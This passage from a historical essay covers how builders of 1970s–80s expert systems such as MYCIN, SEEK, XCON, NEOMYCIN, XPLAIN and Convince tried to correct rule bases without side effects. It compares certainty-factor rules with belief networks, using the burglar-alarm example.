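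Jan Aikins, another member of the group, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of Yu's system. Yu answered that adding a rule to MYCIN was easy but justifying it wasn't, and that the difficulty came when the program then started recommending the wrong therapy. He thought the doctor would do better with the meningitis rules, which came with guidelines for choosing numbers, than with the older bacteremia rules. He thought it likely that someone outside the project could make the system malfunction by adding a bacteremia rule, which is the kind of rule that repaired Albert Hall's diagnosis.

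Bruce Buchanan worried instead that a change to the engine might mean revising Yu's rules, because Yu had fitted his scale to a formula that the group hoped to improve. But van Melle's new formula of about 1977 did not change how purely positive evidence was treated, so Yu's sums for supporting evidence would still have been correct.

On March 3 Clancey sent round a memo that largely withdrew his complaint about small numbers and replaced it with a broader one. The trouble, he now thought, could affect any rules that weren't independent, whatever their size. He illustrated this with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

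- If the forecast gives a 20 percent chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (-0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

Each rule seemed valid to Clancey on its own. But for a cloudy summer day with a forecast of possible rain, the formula then in use gives 0.19 - 0.9 = -0.71, which is strong evidence against rain. Clancey's own estimate was 0.5 in favor, because clouds and such forecasts are ordinary in winter and he gave them much more weight in summer. (Van Melle's later formula gives -0.88, which is even further off.) Adjusting the three numbers can't fix this. In the formula, a rule that counts against rain always lowers the total, but Clancey found the forecast more convincing in summer than when he didn't know the season. He would have to write new rules for combinations of these conditions.

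Clancey admitted he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". He was somewhat embarrassed to find that Shortliffe had already addressed the problem in his thesis. Shortliffe required experts to put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule, and called for each new rule to be checked against the others.

Clancey's memo included a test of whether rules are independent. For every set of rules that could apply together, someone asks the expert how certain the conclusion would be and compares the answer with the formula's result. The test is good but hardly practical. The six rules behind Teiresias's CATEGORY-IS model can form 57 combinations of two or more. Many are medically impossible, but someone has to go through them all to find out which.

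The group also didn't want fully independent rules. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so with a separate rule for each, MYCIN can still reach a sensible answer if one measurement is missing or wrong. But when both are available, nothing in the engine stops it from counting the overlapping evidence twice. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes several ways to limit the damage, such as grouping related findings in one rule or choosing numbers that allow for the overlap, but calls them "not entirely satisfactory". They also require whoever writes a rule to know about the others. When several experts contributed, the best solution the group found was to appoint a knowledge base "czar" to keep the rules consistent, rather than let each specialist correct the program alone.

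### How much the exact numbers mattered

Yu and Clancey had disagreed about a question that they could test, and in 1979 Clancey did so with Greg Cooper. They took ten meningitis cases from a formal evaluation of MYCIN and ran them repeatedly, each time rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. The results, from *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, were:

| Positive values allowed, besides 0 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with different therapy |
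|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5, 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Rounding to multiples of 0.2 turned all of Yu's certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 into either 0 or 0.2, but the recommended therapy did not change for any patient. The group concluded that experts needed only four or five degrees of strength and did not have to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8.

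That conclusion about precision is fair, but the prescriptions stayed stable largely because one drug often covers many organisms. Rounding to multiples of 0.2 changed the diagnosis in three cases out of ten. The experiment is also weak evidence about corrections. Rounding raises some numbers and lowers others, so the errors can partly cancel, whereas a new rule for *Streptococcus* shifts the result in one direction. And since Clancey and Cooper changed only the numbers, they didn't test what happens when someone adds a rule whose evidence overlaps with that of existing rules.

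### Rerunning old cases

The group's main safeguard against side effects was rerunning its library of old cases overnight. A rerun catches a change in advice whatever the cause, so nobody has to understand how the rules interact. EMYCIN was a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, meant for building expert systems in other fields. It could also compare each result with a stored correct answer and explain where the reasoning had gone wrong.

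A library reveals side effects only in the patients it contains. Clancey noted in his memo that the most objectionable combinations of rules are the ones nobody anticipated. Old cases may not include them. The flaw in Rule 383, the repair for Albert Hall, would show up only if the library contained a patient with primary bacteremia from a gram-positive organism that had entered through the gut.

### The ONCOCIN rule checker

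A program can also look for problems by comparing the rules with one another, without testing them on patient cases. EMYCIN did a little of this when someone entered a rule. It reported contradictions, where two rules had the same conditions but conflicting conclusions, and cases where one rule was a narrower version of another.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a more thorough checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating cancer patients in experimental drug trials. They doubted that even hundreds of test runs could guarantee a fully debugged knowledge base, and a new system may not be able to run any cases until most of its rules are in place. Their checker looks for four kinds of problem:

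- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- Missing rules: no rule covers a situation in which the program needs an answer.

The checker first groups rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it lists the conditions in the rules, builds a table of every combination of the conditions' values, and marks which rules apply in each row.

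In the published example, someone has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether this introduced errors. The rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a combination called CVP, based on whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of treatment, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. These three yes-or-no conditions give a table of eight rows, one for each combination. The checker finds that Rules 67 and 667 are redundant and that Rules 69 and 600 conflict. Two rows, both for patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose, have no rule. For one of these, the checker drafts the missing rule in English and leaves the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

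Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while they were building ONCOCIN. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had given a rule the wrong context. One "missing" rule described a combination of conditions that made no sense, and discussing it led the team to realize that several yes-or-no attributes were really different values of a single one. Both experts and engineers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules, which made the rules easier to change. The report gives no counts of errors, so it is hard to say how much the checker improved ONCOCIN's advice.

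The method worked well here because ONCOCIN's rules had no certainty factors. Each value was either settled or not, and once a rule had settled it, the program tried no more rules for it. A redundant rule does no harm in such a system until someone corrects one copy but not the other. In MYCIN, the same redundancy would count the evidence twice. But MYCIN's rules could also overlap deliberately, with a general rule supplying some evidence and a narrower one adding a little more. No program could determine from the form of the rules whether an overlap was intended. The three rules for *Streptococcus* would pass all four checks if they used different findings, because they neither conflict nor repeat one another, and their effect comes entirely from the sum of their evidence.

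A table also cannot reveal that a dose is medically wrong if the rules agree on it. Later checkers examined more of the logic. CHECK, a program for an expert system framework at Lockheed, also looked for rules that depend on one another in a circle and for conditions that the expert system could never reach. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* explains that CHECK drew a chart of which rules depended on which. An expert can use such a chart to see where the effects of a change could spread, but not whether they would be harmful.

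### SEEK: choosing a repair by its effect on all cases

Peter Politakis and Sholom Weiss at Rutgers University used old cases to suggest corrections as well as to test them. In *A System for Empirical Experimentation with Expert Knowledge* (1982), they note that Teiresias didn't directly determine how a new rule affected cases that the program had already processed. Their own program, SEEK, worked on rules for diagnosing rheumatic diseases. It had 121 stored cases with known diagnoses, and a diagnosis counted as correct if at least two of three rheumatologists agreed on it.

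The rules have a restricted form. For each disease, the experts list major and minor findings. A rule then requires a certain number of each, sometimes with other findings that must be present or absent, and concludes that the disease is possible, probable or definite. SEEK uses the cases to suggest which rules are too strict or too loose. In the published example, it proceeds as follows:

1. It diagnoses all 121 cases and compares the results with the stored answers. The rules get 89 right, but only 9 of the 33 cases of mixed connective tissue disease, which has features of several other diseases.
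2. For each patient it got wrong, it finds the rule for the correct disease that came closest to applying and could have overridden the error. It marks this rule as too strict, and marks the rule behind the wrong diagnosis as too loose.
3. It adds up the marks. Rule 56 requires three major findings to conclude that mixed connective tissue disease is possible. It has eight marks for being too strict and none for being too loose.
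4. It uses eleven rules of thumb to turn such patterns into proposals. For Rule 56, it proposes requiring one major finding fewer.
5. It makes the change provisionally, reruns every case and shows the results to the expert, who can accept or reject the change.

When the rule requires two major findings instead of three, the program gets 17 of the 33 cases right, and 97 of 121 overall. The change loses no correct diagnoses of other diseases. An expert therefore sees the side effects on the stored cases before deciding whether to keep the change.

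The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a tie that included the right diagnosis could count as correct. *Empirical Analysis and Refinement of Expert System Knowledge Bases* (Weiss and Kulikowski, 1990) reprints a 1988 paper on SEEK's successor, SEEK2, with a sample session that begins with the same change. For the first patient, the original rules give three wrong diagnoses, all at the lowest level of confidence. The changed rule adds the right one at the same level, and the session's settings count the resulting four-way tie as correct. That may be reasonable in rheumatology, where the diseases overlap and even experts disagree, but a physician wanting a single diagnosis might not consider the case solved.

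SEEK's calculations were feasible partly because its rules don't add up evidence as MYCIN's do. If several rules support the same disease, the program uses only the strongest conclusion, so a third weak rule can't lift a disease over a threshold. Rule 56 does accumulate evidence by counting findings, but the count is visible within that one rule, much as Clancey had wanted. As a result, SEEK's rule language is narrower, and Politakis and Weiss concede that major and minor findings and three levels of confidence won't suit every subject. The paper on SEEK2 also warns that its statistics may be less useful in a system that combines confidence scores, which would include MYCIN.

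SEEK2 could run the whole cycle without an expert. It tried each suggested change on all the cases, kept the one with the largest net gain, and repeated this until nothing helped. It started with 88 of 121 cases correct and got all 121 right after trying 199 changes and keeping ten. In a fairer test, the researchers let it adjust the rules on some of the cases and then scored it on the rest. It averaged 94.5 percent over 15 such runs, which is still very good, but the perfect score had overstated how well the rules would do with new patients. The expert still had the final say and might reject some of the ten changes as medically unsound.

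Another experiment in the same report shows how much damage stored cases can fail to reveal. Weiss and Kulikowski took a set of rules for diagnosing faults in computer networks, made random changes to it, and let their program repair the result. One, two or even four changes caused no wrong answers on the 74 stored cases. After 256 changes, the rules got only 47 cases right, but six repairs raised this to 72. Six repairs can hardly have undone 256 changes, so most of the damage was probably still in the rules, where the 74 cases couldn't reveal it.

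### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The network rules came from Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer that also had one of the best-known expert systems in industry. XCON, originally called R1, took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, worked out which parts were missing or incompatible, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. McDermott (1981) reports in *R1* that Digital's manufacturing organization had used it regularly since January 1980.

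Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. Many of these changes must have had nothing to do with mistakes, since Digital kept bringing out new products that could make a previously correct rule wrong.

Changing one rule in XCON could affect others by changing the partly finished configuration they applied to. XCON didn't use certainty factors, so its rules couldn't affect one another through a sum of weak evidence. At each step, the program applied a rule that fit the configuration so far. If someone changed a rule that placed a component early on, later rules might apply to a different arrangement and produce different results, even though nobody had edited them.

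Maintainers at Digital made the changes. The product knowledge was too complex for one person to keep up with, so the project divided the rules into modules and let the maintainers specialize in different parts of the product line. Even so, Soloway and colleagues found that XCON was becoming harder to change, although its performance was still satisfactory. To make maintenance easier, Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

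## What the rules left out

To change a rule safely, a person has to know why it is there. Each of MYCIN's rules had conditions, a conclusion and a certainty factor, but did not include the reasons behind it. William Clancey argues in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that people who hadn't written the rules found them difficult to modify. Without the reasons, a specialist could agree with a rule and still not know whether an exception to it would be right.

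### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules is that a patient under eight shouldn't get the antibiotic tetracycline. Any physician can understand this. But the rule joins the first step of an argument to the last and skips the steps between, which Clancey restores:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation.
3. The permanent teeth turn dark.
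4. People don't want dark teeth, so this is an undesirable change to the body.
5. The program should therefore avoid tetracycline.

The rule against giving tetracycline to young children rests partly on chemistry, because the drug binds to developing teeth and darkens them, and partly on a social judgment that dark teeth are undesirable. If tetracycline is the only drug available for a child with a potentially fatal infection, a physician who knows these reasons can see that dark teeth are the lesser harm and break the rule. Someone who knows only the rule might think that tetracycline is deadly to small children.

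The rule doesn't explain its age limit either. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) gives the limit as seven instead of eight, and nothing in either version of the rule would help a reader choose between the two numbers.

Researchers often called rules like this "compiled knowledge", by analogy with a program that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. Clancey accepted the term only in the sense that somebody could expand the rules into the steps behind them. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively, so they probably hadn't worked through the steps and then left them out. The expansion also has no natural end, and for tetracycline it soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds.

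The kind of reason behind a rule also affects what evidence would justify changing it. Clancey found four kinds in MYCIN:

- Identification: a gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides*, because those are properties of the group.
- Cause: steroids weaken the immune system, so certain bacteria that normally live in the body may be causing the infection.
- Definition: if a patient takes a drug by mouth and absorbs it poorly, the patient hasn't had an adequate dose.
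- Facts about the world: a male patient isn't pregnant.

MYCIN stored all four in the same format. In the causal rules, the certainty factor usually combined an estimate of probability with a judgment about harms and benefits. Rule 578, for example, assigns *Pseudomonas* a certainty factor of 0.5 if a patient with bacterial meningitis has serious burns and no organisms are visible on the stain. In a note later supplied for this rule, a specialist explained that such bacteria invade the tissue under a burn within days and that *Pseudomonas* infection is often fatal. The 0.5 may therefore reflect the danger of missing *Pseudomonas* as well as how common it is. A specialist who learned that *Pseudomonas* was rarer than people had thought might lower the number and unknowingly remove a safety margin.

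### Conditions that work as instructions

Some of the conditions in MYCIN's rules aren't medical evidence at all. Rule 535, in Clancey's simplified version, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The only evidence about the organism is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

In one MYCIN rule, a set of conditions, including that the patient is an alcoholic and is over 17, together provide weak evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). The alcoholism points to these organisms. The age condition is there only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A physician might reasonably delete it, since being over 17 doesn't make either organism more likely. The rule would still be medically sound, but MYCIN could then ask that question about a four-year-old.

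The first three conditions set the context and also control the order of the diagnosis, because MYCIN checks a rule's conditions in sequence. When it reaches one it hasn't settled, it usually tries every rule on the wider question. To establish that meningitis is bacterial, for example, it also tries the rules for viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

About 40 rules contain the same conditions about meningitis and bacteria as Rule 535. Together with Rule 92, the top-level rule, they make MYCIN establish first that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. This plan is sensible, but nobody had written it down as a plan, and it exists only in the order of the conditions.

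In ordinary logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", but in MYCIN the order of a rule's conditions could affect which questions the program asked. If an expert retyped Rule 535 with alcoholism first, because that is the point of the rule, its medical content would stay the same. Yet MYCIN could then ask about drinking even when the patient didn't have meningitis.

The order of MYCIN's questions was partly arbitrary, because the program generally tried the rules that bore on a given topic in numerical order, and the numbers had no medical meaning. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions and alcoholism. These questions came from Rules 511, 533 and 535, which concern three different organisms. A physician watching this couldn't tell which parts of the sequence were planned and which resulted from the numbering. The WHY command wouldn't help, because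 it could only display the rules themselves.

### GUIDON: teaching from MYCIN's rules

Clancey had come to this analysis through work on a tutoring program. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes the program, GUIDON, which used about 450 of MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The student acts as a consultant, asking for facts about a patient and proposing organisms that could be causing the infection. GUIDON compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. It has separate rules for running the conversation, such as when to give a hint.

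The project assumed that students would find specialists' rules understandable and useful. MYCIN had performed well and could already generate explanations. Clancey and his colleagues thought they were just applying existing technology, and they found it "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

One exchange was a turning point for Clancey. A student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. But the student was right. MYCIN had a rule that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is between 15 and 55, *Neisseria* is one of the organisms to consider. MYCIN hadn't yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion about *Neisseria*, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. In a session Clancey had published in 1979, MYCIN's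 conclusions were already available, and GUIDON itself told a student that the patient's age pointed to *Neisseria*.

GUIDON couldn't simply have accepted any fact that appears in a relevant rule. Age is evidence in the rule for *Neisseria*, but in Rule 535 it only prevents a silly question, and the two conditions look alike in the knowledge base. GUIDON did have some annotations that helped distinguish such conditions. Using a physician's description of a common type of rule, it could remove the conditions that all rules of that type shared and pick out the distinctive one, such as the burns in Rule 578. But the age limit in Rule 535 isn't a shared condition, so this method would leave it beside the alcoholism.

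Clancey concluded that rules like MYCIN's were a good basis for a tutoring program but not sufficient. His conclusion is only indirect evidence about correction, because GUIDON's users were students trying to learn the rules, not specialists trying to repair them. A specialist in infectious disease probably already knows what tetracycline does to teeth, but would not learn from medical training that a condition in a rule is there to stop the program from asking a question, or that moving the condition would change the consultation.

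Rebuilding the rules for a later system provided more direct evidence, because Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the conditions were for. He also expected a physician new to MYCIN to struggle with a rule about protein in the spinal fluid. In the specialist's simple summary, a value below 40 suggests viral meningitis, and one above 100 suggests bacterial, fungal or tuberculous meningitis. The rule itself is a table of five ranges, with up to four certainty factors in each. A physician could agree with the summary without knowing whether a certainty factor of 0.3 should be 0.4.

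In *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of later work on explanation, Gilbert (1989) reached a similar view of systems that explain themselves by replaying their rules. A replay can help a knowledge engineer debug the knowledge base. It is much less useful to most other people, because they would also need to know the rules behind it.

### NEOMYCIN: separating strategy from medicine

Clancey began the later system, NEOMYCIN, with Reed Letsinger around 1980. They wanted to take the hidden plan out of the medical rules and write it down separately. Their main source was Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Besides telling students what to ask a patient, Beckett gave them general advice, such as to ask broad questions before narrowing down and to think of serious causes as well as common ones.

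NEOMYCIN stores this kind of advice as metarules, rules about how to use the medical knowledge. Davis had already written metarules for MYCIN, but they mixed strategy with medicine. One applied only to pelvic abscesses and made MYCIN try rules that mentioned the Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mentioned gram-positive rods. The underlying principle, to consider common causes first, was not stated anywhere. NEOMYCIN's metarules contain no medical terms. Under one that Clancey describes, the program should pursue any unusual causes a hypothesis has. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up "unusual causes" in its medical knowledge, finds gram-negative rods, the Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and investigates each in turn.

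This made the strategy much easier to explain. If a physician asks why NEOMYCIN is asking about seizures, it can explain that it is testing the hypothesis of meningitis, and leave out the routine steps of applying rules. The change should also make some revisions easier. Someone adding a new cause of meningitis can label it as common or unusual, without arranging a rule's conditions so that the program considers it at the right moment.

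The separation had drawbacks. By 1986, NEOMYCIN had 75 metarules, grouped into 29 tasks, and they used about 170 kinds of relation between symptoms, diseases and rules. Writing a new metarule often meant defining another relation. Clancey warned that this approach could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge" who might need a lot of help. Because the metarules controlled every question and every inference, changing one could affect cases throughout the system, the kind of side effect that separate rules were supposed to prevent.

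Making everything explicit also had a limit. Clancey and Conrad Bock rewrote the metarules' conditions in a logic language so that other programs could examine them, and Bock also used that language to rewrite the interpreter that runs the metarules. Clancey reports that the new interpreter made NEOMYCIN about ten times slower, and that the procedure became too obscure to read or maintain. They went back to the old interpreter and kept the logic language only for the conditions.

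In 1986 the group was still developing its debugging tools. One program, ODYSSEUS, was meant to infer the reasoning behind a student's questions, and the group hoped it could also suggest changes to the knowledge base. They were testing it on simulated students, which they made by altering NEOMYCIN's knowledge. These tests could show whether ODYSSEUS detected the alterations, but not whether a physician could correct NEOMYCIN more easily than MYCIN.

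### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons

NEOMYCIN made the strategy explicit but mostly left out medical reasons, like the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Clancey had tried to steer physicians away from these reasons because they were a "bottomless pit". William Swartout, at MIT, concentrated on such reasons. He worked with the Digitalis Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to the poisonous one.

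The original advisor could translate its own code into English. For a patient with high blood calcium, it could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it couldn't explain why. The programmers had used the reason when they wrote the code, but the code didn't need it to run. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

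His solution was to have a computer write the advisor and record how it did so. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes the resulting system. A developer gives it two separate bodies of knowledge, a "domain model" of medical facts and a set of "domain principles", which are general methods for treating patients. To write the part of the advisor that deals with high calcium, XPLAIN goes through these steps:

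1. It starts with the goal of anticipating the toxic effects of a drug.
2. It finds a principle for that goal. If a condition in the patient and a high level of the drug can both cause the same dangerous change, reduce the dose for patients with that condition.
3. It searches the domain model for conditions that fit. High calcium and low potassium both do. Like digitalis, each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.
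4. It writes a check for each condition, and keeps a record of the principle and the facts it used.

When the advisor asks for the patient's calcium level, a physician can now type "why" and get the medical reason. Swartout also expected the design to make changes easier. If researchers discovered another condition with the same effect, a developer could add that fact to the domain model and rerun XPLAIN, without finding the right place in the code. Most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would also work for other drugs.

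XPLAIN could explain why a dose should be lower, but it apparently still could not explain the size of the reduction, because the developer had to supply such constants. In one example, the new advisor multiplies the dose by 0.8 when calcium is high.

Writing down the reasons exposed a medical error. The old advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as something that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and cut the dose by a third. In XPLAIN, myxedema didn't fit the principle because its effect didn't add to the others as required. Swartout and his colleagues checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. The disease therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the body excretes the drug. The old advisor's step-by-step explanation of the reduction did not reveal this.

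This is good evidence that recording reasons can reveal faults, but the system's developers, not its users, found this one. XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the old advisor, but Swartout still had to add the routines for judging whether a patient was improving and the model of excretion where myxedema belonged. XPLAIN also couldn't yet explain why effects had to add up for the principle to apply, even though this requirement had exposed the error.

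Swartout had held informal trials in 1979, but with the old advisor. Medical students and fellows ran it and asked questions aloud, and he answered them himself. They asked for reasons, which supports his choice of problem. One was also unsure whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were abnormal but not getting worse. XPLAIN didn't address this kind of confusion, which could lead an expert who had misunderstood a question to blame a sound rule. The trials were meant to collect questions, so they didn't test whether anyone could correct the program.

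### The case for MYCIN's simple rules

Clancey conceded that MYCIN did well in formal evaluations without any of these distinctions, and that the people who wrote its rules saw no need for them. He thought the uniform format might even have been an important asset, because it let the group build and test a program quickly when people knew little about how experts reason.

He also decided against rewriting the rules so that MYCIN would reason through every causal step. Physicians mostly go straight from the evidence to a diagnosis, and use causes afterwards to check that everything fits. If a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, for example, they may ask about recent dental work. A program that always worked through the causes would be slower and might be no more accurate.

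This defense is convincing for ordinary consultations, but the missing reasons matter more in unusual cases. Some years earlier, a form of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley had appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organism there. A physician who understood how the disease spread could explain why patients who had never been to the valley had it, but MYCIN's rules didn't include that knowledge.

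The missing reasons also matter when somebody new changes the rules. In MYCIN, the word "significant" gradually came to mean both that there was evidence of an infection and that a culture was free of contamination. Clancey points out that the program still gave correct answers as long as a rule's author linked the data to whatever the rule was supposed to influence. But a newcomer might write a rule with only the second meaning in mind, and MYCIN would then treat an uncontaminated culture as evidence that the patient was ill.

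## How Convince let users revise a network of beliefs

Convince stored the causes that MYCIN's rules mostly left out. Jin Kim and Judea Pearl developed it at the University of California, Los Angeles, and it was the subject of Kim's 1983 thesis, *CONVINCE*. The name is short for "conversational inference consolidation engine".

*Convince* (Kim and Pearl, 1987) describes a working program for assessing situations in any field. The program drew out the user's view of a situation through a dialogue in stylized English and steered the user's attention to the most relevant issue. It stored that view as a belief network instead of a set of rules, with each link running from a cause to its effect.

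Unlike MYCIN, Convince was not built for a particular subject, so users supplied the beliefs it reasoned from. Correcting it would mostly have meant revising their own account of a situation, perhaps with no settled answer to check it against. Pearl (1986) described the knowledge behind such reasoning as mostly subjective, uncertain and incomplete.

The article's abstract describes how Convince obtained a user's view but doesn't mention a way to revise it later. *GODDESS* (Pearl, Leal and Saleh, 1980) describes an earlier program from the same laboratory that also questioned its users in stylized English and started from their objectives, but Convince's questions may have been quite different. The mathematics that determines what a change to the network would do is much clearer.

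### Support from causes and support from effects

Kim and Pearl explain the method with a story in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983). Mr. Holmes gets a phone call from a neighbor who has heard a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. He is about to rush home when he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away, and a burglary now seems less likely.

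The network has five variables. Burglary and earthquake are both causes of the alarm, the alarm is a cause of the phone call, and the earthquake is a cause of the radio report. Evidence can affect the belief in any of these variables from two directions:

- Predictive support comes from a variable's causes. An earthquake makes an alarm more likely. If a variable has no causes in the network, its prior probability (how likely it is before any evidence) takes their place.
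- Diagnostic support comes from a variable's effects. A phone call about an alarm makes it more likely that the alarm really sounded.

For each possible value of a variable, the program multiplies the two kinds of support. It then normalizes the products, which means dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1. In symbols,

belief(x) = predictive(x) × diagnostic(x) / total.

Keeping predictive and diagnostic support separate prevents evidence from passing back and forth between the same variables. A change in one kind of support on a link doesn't affect the other, so new evidence passes through the network once and stops at the edges. Each variable needs information only from its neighbors, and the number of update steps is at most the length of the longest path in the network.

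The method allows at most one path between any two variables. With two paths, the same evidence could reach a variable twice and count double. Kim and Pearl suggested breaking such loops, for example by dropping the least informative link.

### Changing one number

Suppose a burglary has a prior probability of 0.01 and an earthquake 0.02, the two are independent, and the alarm sounds if and only if at least one of them happens. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the phone call proves the alarm sounded and the radio report proves there was an earthquake.

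Before the phone call, the predictive support is 0.01 for a burglary and 0.99 for no burglary. The call adds diagnostic support. If there was a burglary, the alarm was certain to sound, so the support for a burglary is 1. If there wasn't, only an earthquake could have set it off, so the support for no burglary is 0.02. The two products are

0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198.

Dividing 0.01 by the total of 0.0298 gives a probability of about 0.34 for a burglary. The same method gives about 0.67 for an earthquake.

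Holmes then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which was certain to set off the alarm with or without a burglar. The diagnostic support is therefore 1 in both cases, and the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.01, even though the report did not mention burglars. Kim and Pearl describe the earthquake as a cause that "explains away" the alarm. The effect depends on the alarm having sounded, so the same report would not have changed the probability of a burglary if Holmes had heard it before his neighbor called.

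Now suppose Holmes decides that 0.01 is too low for his neighborhood and changes it to 0.05. This is one edit to one number, and the program can recalculate everything else:

| What Holmes knows | Burglary, prior 0.01 | Burglary, prior 0.05 | Earthquake, burglary prior 0.01 | Earthquake, burglary prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The alarm sounded | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
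| The alarm sounded and there was an earthquake | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The edit also greatly lowered the probability of an earthquake given the alarm, although Holmes changed nothing about earthquakes. This is correct, because if burglaries are more common, they account for more of the alarms, and Holmes doesn't have to work that out himself.

### The same story in rules

A rule base has trouble with this story because the alarm is evidence for two causes at once. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, wrote the story out in MYCIN's format. They pointed out that the obvious rule, "if alarm, then burglary", needs one certainty factor for when Holmes has heard the radio report and another for when he hasn't, but a rule can have only one.

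The way round this is to write a rule for nearly every combination of observations, and their version has seven. For example, the certainty factor for a burglary is 0.8 if there is a phone call but no radio report, and 0.1 if there are both. These rules can give sensible answers, but they leave out the causes. A reader would have to work out that the 0.1 is low because earthquakes set off alarms.

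The rules also multiply as the story grows. Holmes realizes that it is April 1 and that he played a prank on this neighbor a year ago, so the call may be a joke. In the rule base, every combination now needs one version for April 1 and another for other days, which doubles the seven rules to 14. In the belief network, Holmes adds one variable and one link, from the date to the phone call. He has to reconsider how likely a call is with and without an alarm, on April 1 and on other days. He can leave the rest unchanged if the date doesn't affect what burglars and radio announcers do.

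The network helps more with changing the knowledge than with storing it. The original story takes ten probabilities in the network and seven certainty factors in the rules. With April 1 added, the network needs 13 and the rules need 14, but eight of the network's 13 are unchanged from the original. Heckerman and Horvitz concede that a belief network requires extra probabilities and computation, but they expect that expressing the same dependencies in rules would require at least as much. By this count, the original story is an exception, because the network needs three more numbers than the rules.

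In a rule base, Holmes's change to the burglary prior would also have required a change to the rule linking alarms to earthquakes, because how strongly an alarm points to an earthquake depends on how often burglars set alarms off. Under a conversion from probabilities to certainty factors that Heckerman and Horvitz use elsewhere, the rule "if alarm, then earthquake" has a factor of 0.99 when the burglary prior is 0.01, and 0.95 when it is 0.05. The factor measures how much the alarm raises the belief in an earthquake, not the resulting belief. Someone who had learned something new about burglaries would therefore have had to know to edit a rule about earthquakes.

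### Why uncertain rules aren't modular

Davis and King wrote that rules are modular because no rule calls another directly, and that people can remove rules one after another while many systems go on behaving reasonably. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) separates two meanings of "modular." Rules are syntactically modular if people can add or delete one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if adding or deleting one leaves the others as valid as they were. MYCIN's rules were designed to be syntactically modular, and it was easy to assume that they were semantically modular too.

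Rules that hold with certainty usually have both properties. If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, and no other rule can weaken that conclusion unless it directly contradicts it. Uncertain rules are different because the strength of a piece of evidence can depend on what else is known.

The best example uses three urns. One contains a white ball and a black ball, another two white balls, and the third two black balls. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The problem is to judge how strongly a black ball suggests the mixed urn.

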